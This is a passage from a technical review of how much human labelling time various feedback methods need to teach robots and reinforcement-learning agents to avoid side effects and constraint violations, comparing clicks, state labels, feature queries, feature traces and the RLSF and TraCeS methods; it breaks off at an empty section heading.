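In computer vision, *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) compares labels of several granularities under the same time budget. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a photograph to an object class or to the background. The coarsest label lists which of 20 classes appear in the photograph, and the finest outlines every object. The intermediate labels are clicks on objects and squiggles drawn across them.

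| Label | Seconds per image | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|
| List of classes present | 20.0 | 180 |
| List, plus one click per class present | 22.1 | 163 |
| List, plus one click per object | 23.3 | 155 |
| List, plus one squiggle per class present | 34.9 | 103 |
| List, plus an outline of every object | 239.7 | 15 |

Bearman and colleagues measured the times for clicks and squiggles with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the other times from earlier studies. Most of the time in the click rows goes to ruling out absent classes, which takes 18.5 seconds at 1 second per class. The first click on an object took a median of 2.4 seconds, and each further object of the same class took 0.9 seconds.

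With the same annotation time, models trained on clicks were more accurate than models trained on class lists, squiggles or full outlines. The advantage was 2.7 to 20.8 percentage points of mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The click models also used a separate estimate of which pixels probably belonged to an object, which helped determine how far an object extended around the click.

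In *From colouring-in to pointillism*, Benenson and Ferrari (2022) later replaced dense pixel labels with yes-or-no questions about single points. They measured annotators' speed and consistency, trained good segmentation models from the answers, and released 22.6 million point labels covering 4,171 classes.

Marking the harmful step in a run probably takes little extra time, as clicking did in the photographs. A click there took about 1.4 seconds longer than saying only that a class was present, which is close to the 2 seconds assumed for marking a step. Video annotators may need more time because they may have to go back to find the right frame.

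The difference between first and later clicks also gives a rough idea of how much time labelling neighbouring states could save. If state labels took as long as clicks, ten from one scene would take 10.5 seconds and ten from different scenes would take 24. The neighbouring states would be the better choice only if their labels gave more than 44% as much information as the others, which is unlikely if they all show the same robot on the same rug.

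The twelvefold gap between class lists and outlines does not carry over to trajectories. A person can see at a glance that a photograph contains a cat, without tracing the cat. A person who gives one verdict on a trajectory answers far fewer questions, but still has to watch nearly as much of it.

A click is also easier to learn from in a photograph than in a trajectory. Objects in a photograph have visible edges, so a click on one helps label the pixels nearby. Marking a collision in a trajectory gives less information about the steps around it, which may all be harmless. Unlike photographs, a robot's behaviour also changes during training, so annotators have to keep judging new runs. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task and sometimes led to bizarre behaviour.

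### Mistakes and fatigue

Mistakes can make a label less useful, even if it is quick to give. In the photographs, workers wrongly called a class absent only 1.0% of the time, and 7.2% of single clicks landed on the wrong class. Clicking on every object took only 1.2 seconds more per image, but 14.8% of those clicks landed on the wrong class, and workers missed 7.9% of the objects. Bearman and colleagues explain that some of the clicks counted as wrong hit small or blurry objects missing from the reference labels, so the true error rate may be lower.

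Catching mistakes also takes time. Bearman and colleagues put 10 images with known answers into each batch of 50 and required workers to get at least 8 right. If the check images take as long as the others, each useful image takes a quarter more work. Yuan and colleagues first gave crowdworkers on a driving task only a written description, then added worked examples, and then discarded labels from people who did badly on questions that experts had already answered. Accuracy improved at each step and reached 98% agreement with the experts. But the discarded labels also took time to produce, so counting only the remaining ones understates the effort.

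Average times can also hide fatigue. Five hours at 3 to 5 seconds per answer amounts to several thousand comparisons. A tired annotator may slow down, which raises the average, but may also keep the same pace and pay less attention, which doesn't change it. State labels may be especially prone to these lapses in attention, because if 1% of steps are harmful, an annotator gives the same answer 99 times out of 100 and can easily miss the exception.

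### Human and simulated annotators

Chirra et al. and Low et al. got most of their results with simulated annotators, which never get tired or overlook a brief collision. How much human time their methods would save therefore depends on how closely people's answers match the simulated ones.

Christiano and colleagues found that human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones on most simulated robot tasks. On the Atari games, training with human answers often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated ones. Low and colleagues used roughly 4,000 simulated labels on one car task. If human labels of side effects were half as efficient, the task would take about 8,000 of them. At an assumed 12 seconds per run, annotators would need about 27 hours instead of 13.

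Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made a more detailed comparison with 2,033 participants. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using ten rounds of clip comparisons for each task. In one condition the label was the majority vote of 50 people, and in the other a simulated annotator chose the clip with the higher true reward. Training continued long after the last round. The table gives the robot's average score as a fraction of its score when trained directly on the true reward.

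| Task | Up to the last round: human | Up to the last round: simulated | Afterwards: human | Afterwards: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human and simulated labels led to nearly the same scores while labels were still coming in, but the simulated labels did better afterwards. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide the robot as well once its behaviour was close to the target. However, the scoring favours the simulated annotator, because the same reward function produced its labels and scored the final behaviour. If people wanted behaviour slightly different from what that function rewards, their labels would look like mistakes.

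In the first round, the robot trained on human labels scored higher on all three tasks than the one trained on simulated labels. Both kinds of annotator had judged the same clips of mostly random movement, and they agreed on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues think human labels did better because people could call two clips equally good. The simulated annotator always picked a winner, even when neither clip looked anything like walking.

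Agreement among the participants was not a reliable sign of useful labels either. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the human-trained robots fell behind just after that. Training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than training on 100 random pairs for standing and walking, and about the same results for running. Paying several people to label each clip and keeping only the clear cases could therefore cost more and still give worse results.

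The number of labels is a poor measure of human time in this experiment. Participants judged 200 pairs in each round, with 50 votes per pair, and each training run used 100 of those pairs. That is 100 human judgments for every label used in training, which would take nearly seven minutes at 4 seconds per judgment. Metcalf and colleagues needed that many votes to study disagreement. An ordinary project would use far fewer, but even three votes per label would take three times as much human time as a simulated label count suggests.

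In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, crowdworkers' labels led to higher average scores than simulated labels in all five Atari games, and to a success rate of 71% instead of 63% across three driving tasks. With the same learning algorithm, the two kinds of labels worked about equally well for simulated running and jumping robots, and the simulated labels worked better for robot hands. Each result averages only three training runs. The driving annotators had detailed instructions that put avoiding collisions ahead of speed, whereas the simulated annotator added up eight rewards and penalties. People may have an advantage where a formula captures the goal badly, which is often the case with side effects.

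Simulated counts are most likely to mislead when harm is rare. As a robot improves, its remaining violations become less frequent and perhaps briefer. A program with access to the true cost function still catches every one, but a person has to notice them and may miss some.

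## What can be learned from labels on single states and on features?

State labels make brief violations easier to catch, but a robot may face thousands of combinations of states and actions, and nobody will label them all. State labels are practical only if the robot can apply each one to similar states.

### From labels to a new policy

In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed that a deployed agent learn a penalty function from human feedback or its own exploration. The 2022 journal version describes the method in three steps.

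The agent first collects labels on pairs of states and actions. In the simplest version, it picks pairs at random without repeats, and the annotator gives the exact penalty for each. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that people can rarely name an exact penalty, so they also test approvals, corrections and demonstrations. For these, an acceptable action gets a penalty of zero and an unacceptable one gets a fixed penalty, set to the largest in the problem.

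Next, the agent fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the penalty from features of the state. It can then predict a penalty for every state and action, including those nobody labelled.

Finally, the agent plans again. It first considers only the task and works out Q(s, a), the expected task reward if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It keeps an action only if

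max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where the maximum is over all actions a′, δ is the slack (the task reward it may give up) and γ is the discount factor. Among the remaining actions, it chooses those that lead to the lowest predicted penalty. The factor 1 − γ spreads the slack over the whole run, since discounted losses of (1 − γ)δ at every step add up to δ. The rule is cautious. With γ at 0.95, it rules out any action that loses more than a twentieth of the slack at once, even if the whole route would stay within the limit.

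Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, each with five layouts of a 15 × 15 grid. In one, an agent pushes a box to a goal as fast as it can. Pushing the box does severe harm on one type of surface (a penalty of 10), mild harm on another (5), and no harm elsewhere. In the other, a car splashes water if it drives fast through a puddle. The harm is severe if a pedestrian is nearby and mild otherwise. Driving slowly avoids the splash but doubles the cost of the move.

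With 500 labels, exact penalties and strict approvals greatly reduced the harm. Lenient approvals did less well because they gave no information about mild harm. Demonstrations didn't always help more as the budget grew, but they were better than no feedback. At the 5 seconds per new scene assumed earlier, 500 labels would take about 42 minutes, and the largest budget, 7,000 queries, would take nearly 10 hours.

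Corrections made efficient use of labels. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this to the person naming an acceptable action in each state. The car then marks every other action in that state as harmful. It can move in four directions at two speeds, so one correction labels eight actions. But some of those labels are wrong. If a person replaces a fast move through a puddle with a slow one, the car also marks the other three slow moves as harmful, although they would not splash anyone.

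Strict approvals performed worse when every route did some harm, because they cannot separate mild harm from severe harm. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* addresses this by letting the annotator grade each rejected action. Its random forest predicts one of three categories (no harm, mild or severe) instead of a number, and the robot looks up the penalty for that category. The robot also chooses among feedback formats as it learns.

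### Random states or the robot's own path

Approvals in these experiments came from random states, while corrections came from the agent's own route. Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped the queries and found that random ones covered much more of the state space, which they credit for part of the better results. Agents that explored by themselves stayed mostly near their original route but still learned enough to avoid most harm, probably because they had to pass through that region to finish the task.

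Labels from the robot's path may not cover the states it reaches after changing its route. In the vase room, the annotator sees the robot break a vase on the fifth move of the direct route, and the robot switches to the 14-move detour. If the detour crosses a rug that no label has covered, the robot will dirty the rug until someone labels the new route too. Each change of route may need another round of labeling.

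Random queries could have found the rug in the first round, but they use many labels on places the robot has no reason to enter. If the room has 200 squares and the two routes cover 22 of them, only 11% of random queries fall on either route. The annotator must also make sense of a new scene for each query. Corrections avoid this, but the annotator must watch the robot constantly, even during long stretches when it does nothing wrong.

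*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* criticises the use of random states and of the shortest path because either may give an inaccurate picture of the harm. This objection matters most when harmful states are rare or lie off the usual route, and less if the robot can infer harm in unvisited places from features it has already seen.

### How far one label reaches

In the box-pushing task, the random forest received only two state features: whether the agent was pushing the box and what type of surface it was on. There were three surface types, so the whole grid had only six combinations. A label on one square therefore applies to every square with the same surface. If the model had used coordinates, the agent would have needed labels all over the grid's 225 squares and would have learned nothing about any other room.

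The vase room has even fewer combinations. A square either holds a vase or doesn't, and its floor is either carpeted or hard, so four labels would be enough if the annotator is consistent and the robot can find an example of each combination. But if only 1% of squares have a vase on a hard floor, a robot that queries squares at random will need 100 labels on average to find the first one. The number of labels therefore depends more on how rare the harmful combination is than on the size of the room.

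Low and colleagues argue that labels on individual states can be "prohibitively expensive to collect", and give this as a reason to label trajectories instead. That seems too pessimistic for the box pusher. It is more plausible for the tasks they study, where states and actions are continuous and no two states are exactly alike. The learner then has to discover which differences matter, and each label generalizes less.

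A label can also be applied to situations where it is wrong. Suppose the robot can detect vases but not carpet, and annotators give the exact penalty, 5 for breaking a vase on carpet and 10 for breaking one on the hard floor. The two situations look identical to the robot, so a model that minimises squared error will predict the average of the labels. If half the labelled vases stand on carpet, the average is 7.5, and the robot will take 6 extra moves to avoid any vase, including those on carpet, where the penalty should be only 5. If nine in ten stand on carpet, the average is 5.5, and the robot will break any vase that would take 6 extra moves to avoid, including those on the hard floor, where the penalty should be 10.

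The result is worse if the robot cannot detect vases at all. Suppose that 10 of 200 squares hold a vase on the hard floor. The robot learns an average penalty of 0.5 for entering any square, so the 8-move route now has a total penalty of 12 and the 14-move detour has a total penalty of 21. The gap between them has grown from 6 to 9, so accurate labels have given the robot a stronger incentive not to go around the vase.

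In a version of this test, Saisubramanian and colleagues trained the box pusher on labels with only one feature, whether it was pushing, and the car on labels with only its speed. Both agents became worse at avoiding harm. The car could still avoid every splash by driving slowly everywhere, but only if it had enough slack to double the cost of each move.

Changing the room may take less human effort than adding the missing feature. In another box-pushing experiment, the agent had no slack and its state did not record where the rug and vase were. Feedback with a budget of 500 did not prevent the harm. A simulated helper that saw at most five runs of the agent could prevent it by choosing from 24 changes to the room, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving the vase. This works where somebody controls the layout, as in a home or a warehouse, but not on a street, where a driver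 cannot remove the pedestrians.

### Blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies what an agent can learn from labels when different situations look identical to it, a problem called state aliasing. Its example is a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, a street with an ambulance looks the same to the car as a street without one, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the simulator cannot correct this.

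They define a blind spot as a state, as the agent perceives it, that matches at least one real situation in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable. Under this definition, a single rejection proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals can prove that it is safe, because the action may be unacceptable in another situation that looks the same to the agent, such as one with an ambulance.

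Approvals make a blind spot less likely. If 5% of the situations behind one perceived state are harmful, 45 labels on random examples still have a 10% chance of missing all of them. If 1% are harmful, it takes about 230 labels to reduce that chance to 10%. Each perceived state needs its own labels, so the total number of labels rises quickly when there are many states.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore look for patterns across states. Their method first estimates how noisy the labels are and combines each state's labels into one judgment. It then trains a classifier to predict which other states are blind spots, giving extra weight to the rare positive examples and adjusting the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. This works only if blind spots are correlated with something the agent can perceive. For example, a car that cannot recognise an ambulance may still detect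 that a vehicle is unusually large.

The agent uses these predictions to decide when to ask a person for help, without changing its policy. Averaging the penalties, as in the vase example, makes the agent act the same way in two situations that need different actions. If the agent asks for help, the person can choose an action for each situation. But asking also moves some human effort from training to everyday use, where it is not included in a label budget.

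In tests on two simulated games, the method predicted blind spots better than the baselines. Corrections were informative because they were feedback on the agent's own actions. Demonstrations gave mixed results. Sometimes they included no states near those where the agent would make mistakes, so blind spots went undiscovered. Other times, the agent learned enough from them to avoid dangerous regions altogether.

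Demonstrations also produce false alarms, since a person may choose a different action from the agent when both are harmless. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried a review after each demonstration, in which the agent asks only about the states where its choice differed from the person's. If the agent would have acted differently at 5 of a demonstration's 14 moves, the annotator answers 5 questions.

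### Asking which features may change

The switch-room robot of Zhang and colleagues treats every feature it is unsure about as forbidden, so it has to choose which permissions to ask for. To find the features that matter, it first plans as though it could change anything, and its best route crosses the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden. The new route moves a box and opens a door, so those two features become relevant too. The robot keeps forbidding combinations of the relevant features and replanning until no new ones appear. In this room, the relevant features are the carpet, an inner door and two boxes. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or the exterior door, because no answer about them could change its best route.

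In principle, the robot has to plan once for every combination of relevant features, or 16 times here. Zhang and colleagues skip a combination when an earlier plan avoids everything in it and is still the best option. This removes 11 of the 16 combinations.

If the user will answer only one question about k features, the robot has to choose which to include. Zhang and colleagues measure each possible question by its maximum regret, which is the most that the robot could lose by asking it instead of the best alternative:

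MR(Q) = max over π′ of [V(π′) − V(best policy that changes only features in both Q and π′)]

Q is the set of features in the question, V is the expected task reward, and π′ ranges over the robot's candidate plans that change at most k uncertain features. The robot asks the minimax-regret query, which is the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the robot's route across the carpet takes 8 moves. Its route takes 10 if it moves the first box and opens the door, 11 if it moves the second box and opens the door, and 14 if it opens only the door. A route that changes nothing takes 20. The robot may ask about two features.

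| Question | Worst case | Best possible route | Robot's route after the answer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User allows the door and first box, but not the carpet | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Carpet and first box | User allows the door and first box, but not the carpet | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Door and first box | User allows only the carpet | 8 | 20 | 12 |

The other three pairs have a regret of at least 10, so the robot asks about the carpet and the door. Permission to move a box would be useless without permission to open the door.

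Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random rooms, each a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. It always found a query as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and it took less time. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even a random choice worked well. The experiments measured regret and computing time and had no human participants.

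Asking about all four relevant features in the switch room would take 8 seconds, assuming 2 seconds per feature. Hundreds of state labels would take far longer, but this comparison favors feature queries. Zhang's robot starts with a complete model of the room and a list of everything in it, while Saisubramanian's agent starts with no information about which features are connected with harm.

The method also assumes that whether the robot may change one feature is independent of whether it may change the others. A user who doesn't want one box moved may well feel the same about the rest, in which case one question could cover them all. Permission can also be conditional, as when a user lets the robot open a door only if it closes the door afterwards. Zhang and colleagues can treat "may change if restored" as a separate question, but the robot then has to compute more plans.

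In Zhang and colleagues' later paper, the robot asks questions until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that a robot that stops when it finds no safe policy is unsuitable where some harm is unavoidable. Stopping makes sense if the only route would injure someone, but it makes less sense if every route crosses carpet and somebody still needs the box.

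### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

Some features vary by degree, such as how close a robot comes to a person. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop. Its owner pushes the arm aside, but the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, so its features cannot account for the push. The robot detects this by estimating how well its features explain the correction, and if the estimate is too low, it asks the person for feature traces.

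To give a feature trace, the person places the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot assumes that the feature falls from about 1 to about 0 along the way. Every earlier state should therefore rank above every later one, and each pair becomes a training example. A neural network learns a feature value φ(s) for each state, using the formula

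P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Training adjusts the network to make the observed orderings more probable. Because the formula allows for mistakes, a brief movement in the wrong direction has little effect. The robot also treats the starting points of different traces as ties, and likewise their end points, so that all traces share one scale.

A trace of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs. In the experiments with a real arm, an expert's traces averaged 39 states, which gives 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs and 90 ties. Most of these pairs add no new information, however, since the 38 comparisons between neighbouring states in each trace imply the other 703.

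The paper reports its results in traces rather than minutes. At 2 seconds each, labelling 39 states one at a time would take 78 seconds, so a trace saves time if the person can position and move the arm faster than that. But neighbouring positions are nearly the same, so five well-spaced ratings might describe the change almost as well in 10 seconds. A fairer argument for traces is that the person chooses informative states, including bad ones that a competent robot would rarely visit.

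Bobu and colleagues tested traces with twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, who used a cursor to move a simulated arm because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person gave ten practice traces and then ten for each of three features: distance from the table, from the laptop, and from a person (with more space needed in front than at the side). The features they taught had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of an untrained network. The difference between participants and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

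The robot still had to learn from an expert's correction how much each new feature mattered. The resulting reward was closer to the true one than a reward inferred from ten expert demonstrations, even when the study participants had taught the features. The demonstrations had an advantage in this comparison because experts gave them on the real arm. On that arm, the demonstrations were also longer than the experts' traces, averaging 61 states.

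*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches each feature separately with traces and then gives demonstrations that show how to combine them.

The study told participants which features to teach, so it doesn't show whether people can work out for themselves what a robot has missed. Traces suit features such as the distance a robot should keep from a child. Like sketched curves, though, they are a poor fit for sudden harm such as a breaking vase, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to find discontinuous features cumbersome to teach. A yes-or-no state label suits the vase better.

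Traces can add a missing feature only if the robot's sensors record the relevant facts. The arm's raw data included the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, so a network could compute the distance to the laptop. If nothing in the data distinguishes carpet from hard floor, a network cannot learn the difference, however many traces people provide.

### When the robot and the person lack a shared word

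The question "May I change the vase?" only works if the robot can recognise a vase and the person means the same thing by the word. Zhang's robot has this vocabulary from the start. A robot that sees only camera images may have none, in which case someone has to connect the words to images.

Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, use state labels to teach an agent concepts it lacks. Their system, PRESCA, keeps a vocabulary of concepts that both users and the agent understand. They tested it in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where an agent has to deliver a ladder. The agent can make one from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area, but the user wants it to stay out of that area. If the agent has no concept for the storage area, PRESCA shows the user individual states, and the user labels whether the concept is present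 in each. PRESCA trains an image classifier on these labels, and the agent then learns to avoid states where the classifier detects the concept.

Asking these questions about random states would waste the user's time. Suppose that a classifier needs 100 positive examples and that the agent is in the storage area in 1% of states. The user would have to label about 10,000 random states, which would take 5.6 hours at 2 seconds each.

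PRESCA finds likely examples by asking the user how the new concept relates to a known one. For example, the agent can pick up the broken ladder only inside the storage area, and it already recognises when it holds that ladder. So the state just before it picks up the ladder must be in the storage area. States a few moves away are probably in the area too, and states from elsewhere are probably not. If half the states that PRESCA selects are positive, the user needs to label only 200, which takes less than seven minutes.

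This shortcut requires the user to understand the task well enough to supply the causal link, unless a symbolic model of the task already contains it. Some links are also ambiguous. An agent can get a working ladder by repairing a broken one or by building one from planks, so the event doesn't show whether it had a broken ladder or planks before. If several unknown concepts lie between the new concept and the nearest known one, PRESCA has to learn those too.

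Once PRESCA has learned a concept, later users can refer to it without teaching it again. If ten people use the storage-area concept, the labeling time for its 200 labels averages 40 seconds per person. For a concept that matters to one person in one room, labeling the harmful states directly may be quicker.

A shared vocabulary still doesn't help with harm that nobody has thought to name. An annotator can reject a move before they or the robot's designers have a word for what is wrong with it. If the robot's features can't explain the rejection, the robot could then ask for a feature trace or a new concept, much as Bobu's robot asks for traces after a correction it can't explain.

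## Can verdicts on whole trajectories be turned into penalties on single steps?

An annotator can reject a whole run without naming a feature or picking out a step, so the learner has to infer which steps to penalise. Chirra and colleagues copy each verdict to every step it covers. Low and colleagues instead estimate, after every step, the probability that the run is still acceptable.

### Copying a verdict to every step

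Chirra and colleagues call their method RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback). A neural network gives each state-action pair a probability p of being safe. Because the annotator rejects a segment if any step in it is unsafe, the segment is safe only if every step is:

p(segment) = p(step 1) × p(step 2) × … × p(step k)

The natural way to train the network is to adjust the step probabilities to make the annotator's verdicts as likely as possible. This is simple for an accepted segment, since raising every p makes acceptance more likely. For a rejected segment, training has to raise 1 − p(segment), which is harder. An untrained network might give every step a probability of 0.5, and over 500 steps the product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The network then already predicts the rejection with near certainty, so the verdict has almost no effect on the step probabilities. If every p is close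 to 1 instead, the loss from a rejection becomes extremely steep. When Chirra and colleagues tried this, the gradients (which determine how far training changes each estimate) started large and then quickly vanished or exploded.

RLSF avoids the problem by treating every step of a rejected segment as unsafe. In the formula, it replaces 1 − ∏p with ∏(1 − p). Training then becomes ordinary classification of single steps. If a run of 500 steps is rejected, all 500 are labelled "unsafe", even if only one of them broke a vase.

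Suppose that a step occurs g times in accepted segments and b times in rejected ones. Training minimises

−g log p − b log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = g / (g + b). RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if p is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Breaking a vase never occurs in an accepted run, so it has p = 0 and a cost of 1. But suppose the robot crosses a harmless corridor in 100 runs, and the annotator rejects 60 of them because of vases elsewhere. The corridor has p = 40 / 100 = 0.4, so RLSF marks it unsafe too.

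Chirra and colleagues prove that the new loss is never smaller than the original one, so RLSF minimises an upper bound, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose one step in a 500-step run broke a vase. The correct estimates are p = 0 for that step and p = 1 for the other 499. Those estimates give an original loss of zero, but the new loss is infinite because it penalises the 499 estimates of p = 1.

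They expect such mistakes to become rarer with more data or shorter segments. Shorter segments help because the corridor then shares a label with fewer other steps. More data helps only if the new runs differ from the old ones. With 6,000 rejected runs and 4,000 accepted ones, the corridor still has p = 0.4. If the robot improves after the first 100 runs and the annotator accepts 40 of the next 50 runs through the corridor, p rises to 80 / 150 = 0.53, and RLSF marks the corridor safe.

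For a harmless step that occurs once in every run, p is the share of runs the annotator accepts. RLSF therefore marks all such steps unsafe whenever the annotator rejects more than half the runs. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, this happens when runs are longer than 69 steps.

### Does the error only make the agent cautious?

Chirra and colleagues prove that RLSF may mark a harmless step unsafe but never marks a harmful step safe. A policy's learned cost is therefore at least as high as its true cost, so any policy whose learned cost is within the limit also has a true cost within the limit.

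The proof assumes an annotator who never accepts a segment containing an unsafe step. In practice, RLSF can tolerate some mistakes, because a harmful step keeps its cost of 1 as long as the annotator rejects more than half the runs that contain it. If the annotator misses a collision in 20 of the 100 runs that contain it, p is 0.2, below the cut-off of 0.5. If they miss it in 60, p is 0.6 and RLSF treats the collision as safe.

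The proof also assumes that every state-action pair appears in the labelled data, which is much harder to satisfy. Most of the benchmark tasks have continuous states, so no finite set of runs can include every state, and the network has to extrapolate to the rest. If no labelled run includes a glass table, the network may treat the table as ordinary floor. Chirra and colleagues send runs with unfamiliar states to the annotator, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

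Excess caution can also become permanent. If the robot wrongly treats the corridor as unsafe, it stops going there, so the annotator never sees the harmless crossings that would correct the mistake. Wrongly treating a place as safe tends to be corrected, because the robot keeps going there and the annotator rejects those runs. Chirra and colleagues suggest that avoiding places wrongly treated as unsafe is one reason their agent became too cautious when it kept only the latest 100,000 steps of feedback, or about two rounds of data collection. They also suspect that the agent forgot what it had learned from older labels.

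A cautious agent may fail at its task. If the cost limit is zero and the corridor is the only way to the goal, no policy can reach the goal within the limit. In one task, Car Circle, Chirra and colleagues added a constant to the limit, and the agent performed better with larger constants. But the safety guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the error in the learned cost, which the designer doesn't know.

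### How many labels RLSF needed

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF with a simulated annotator on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. On seven of the benchmarks, RLSF reached about 80% or more of the performance of an agent trained on the true cost, even though they compared it with that agent's best run.

The number of labels varied widely because some tasks needed one label per run and others needed one per step. The last column below is the number of runs multiplied by the number of labels per run.

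| Task | Runs shown | Steps per run | Steps per label | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 647 |
| Point Circle | 890 | 500 | 500 | 890 |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,170 |
| Lane Change | 3,511 | 100 | 1 | 351,000 |
| Car Push | 3,368 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.4 million |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 million |

In Point Circle, a robot earns reward for circling but must stay between two boundaries. With 890 verdicts, the RLSF agent earned an average reward of 36.4 and broke this rule in 1.9% of steps. The agent given the true cost earned 45.3 and broke it in 0.4%. At the 0.1 seconds per step assumed earlier, a person would need about 13 hours to give these verdicts.

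In Point Goal, a robot drives to a goal and must avoid obstacles. RLSF earned nearly as much reward as the agent that knew the true cost (24.7 against 26.2) and stayed below the cost limit. But 7.9 million labels at 2 seconds each would take about 4,400 hours. Even if a person could label 200 frames per minute, as annotators did when sketching curves over video, they would take about 660 hours.

Longer segments work badly in Point Goal because collisions are brief. If a collision lasts 5 steps in a run of 1,000, copying the verdict to every step mislabels the other 995. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments, RLSF overestimated the cost much more in Point Goal than in Point Circle, and performance dropped significantly.

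The cost limit in Point Goal probably adds to the problem. It allows an average cost of 40 per run, and the trained agent averaged 35, so most runs by a successful agent would contain a collision. An annotator who rejected every run with a collision would reject most of them, and the verdicts would barely distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

Long segments would also have failed in the driving scenarios, because none from the untrained car would have been accepted. That would have left g at zero for every step, so RLSF would have marked everything unsafe. Coarser labels might have become usable once the car had learned to drive, but Chirra and colleagues kept the segment length fixed within each task.

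Once RLSF has learned a cost function, other robots can use it. Chirra and colleagues used the costs learned with a simple robot, Point, to train Doggo, which is harder to control. They left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost function so that it would transfer. In the circling task, Doggo broke the rule in 0.18% of steps with the transferred costs, compared with 0.63% with the true ones, but it earned less reward with the transferred costs (2.00 against 2.69). Doggo needed no new labels, which halves the labelling time per robot.

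### A running probability of no violation

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, estimates the probability that a run has not yet violated the constraint. Since later actions cannot undo a violation, this probability can only stay the same or fall. Each step multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1:

f_t = P(no violation by step t) / P(no violation by step t − 1)

Multiplying the factors f_t for all steps gives the probability that the whole run is acceptable, because the intermediate probabilities cancel. TraCeS defines the cost of a step as −log f_t, so a step that leaves the probability unchanged has zero cost.

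Suppose that the robot breaks a vase on move 5 of its 8-move route, and that the estimator has learned to recognise this.

| Move | Probability of no violation so far | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.90 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |

The moves after the vase breaks cost nothing, even though the run is already unacceptable. RLSF would have copied the rejection to all eight.

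The estimator is a small recurrent network that processes the run one step at a time and keeps a summary of the steps so far. Low and colleagues train it directly on the annotator's labels, using the kind of likelihood that Chirra and colleagues found unstable. Their network outputs the logarithms of the factors and sums them, and it limits how far one step can lower the probability. Checkpoint labels also help, because many of them cover only the first part of a run.

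Fitting the verdicts directly can avoid penalizing the corridor. Suppose all 100 runs cross it and 60 of them also break a vase. The likelihood is highest when crossing the corridor has a factor of 1 and breaking a vase has a factor near 0, because these factors predict every verdict correctly. But if every run that crosses a rug also breaks a vase, penalizing either one fits the verdicts equally well. Low and colleagues accordingly describe the learned costs as a substitute useful for control, and don't claim to recover the true cost of each step.

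The agent must then find a policy whose runs are acceptable with probability at least d, which Low and colleagues set at 0.9. Standard constrained reinforcement learning needs a sum of costs, whereas this condition averages a product of factors. Jensen's inequality provides the link, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The condition therefore holds, according to the estimator, whenever

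average total cost per run ≤ −log d

For d = 0.9, the limit is 0.105.

This limit can be much stricter than a 90% acceptance rate. Suppose nine runs in ten certainly contain no violation and the tenth is like the run in the table, with a 0.02 probability of being acceptable. The average probability is 0.902, which is above 90%. But the tenth run has a total cost of 3.91, so the average cost is 0.39, nearly four times the limit. To stay within the limit, the agent could have only about one such run in 37.

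Low and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between the two conditions, but it becomes very loose for long runs. The bound and the inequality also concern the estimator's predictions, so if the estimator doesn't recognise a kind of harm, the agent can satisfy the limit and still produce runs that a person would reject.

The results were similar when d was 0.8, 0.9 or 0.99, although one of the four tasks went slightly over its cost limit at 0.8. At 0.5, all four went over their limits.

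### RLSF and TraCeS on the same tasks

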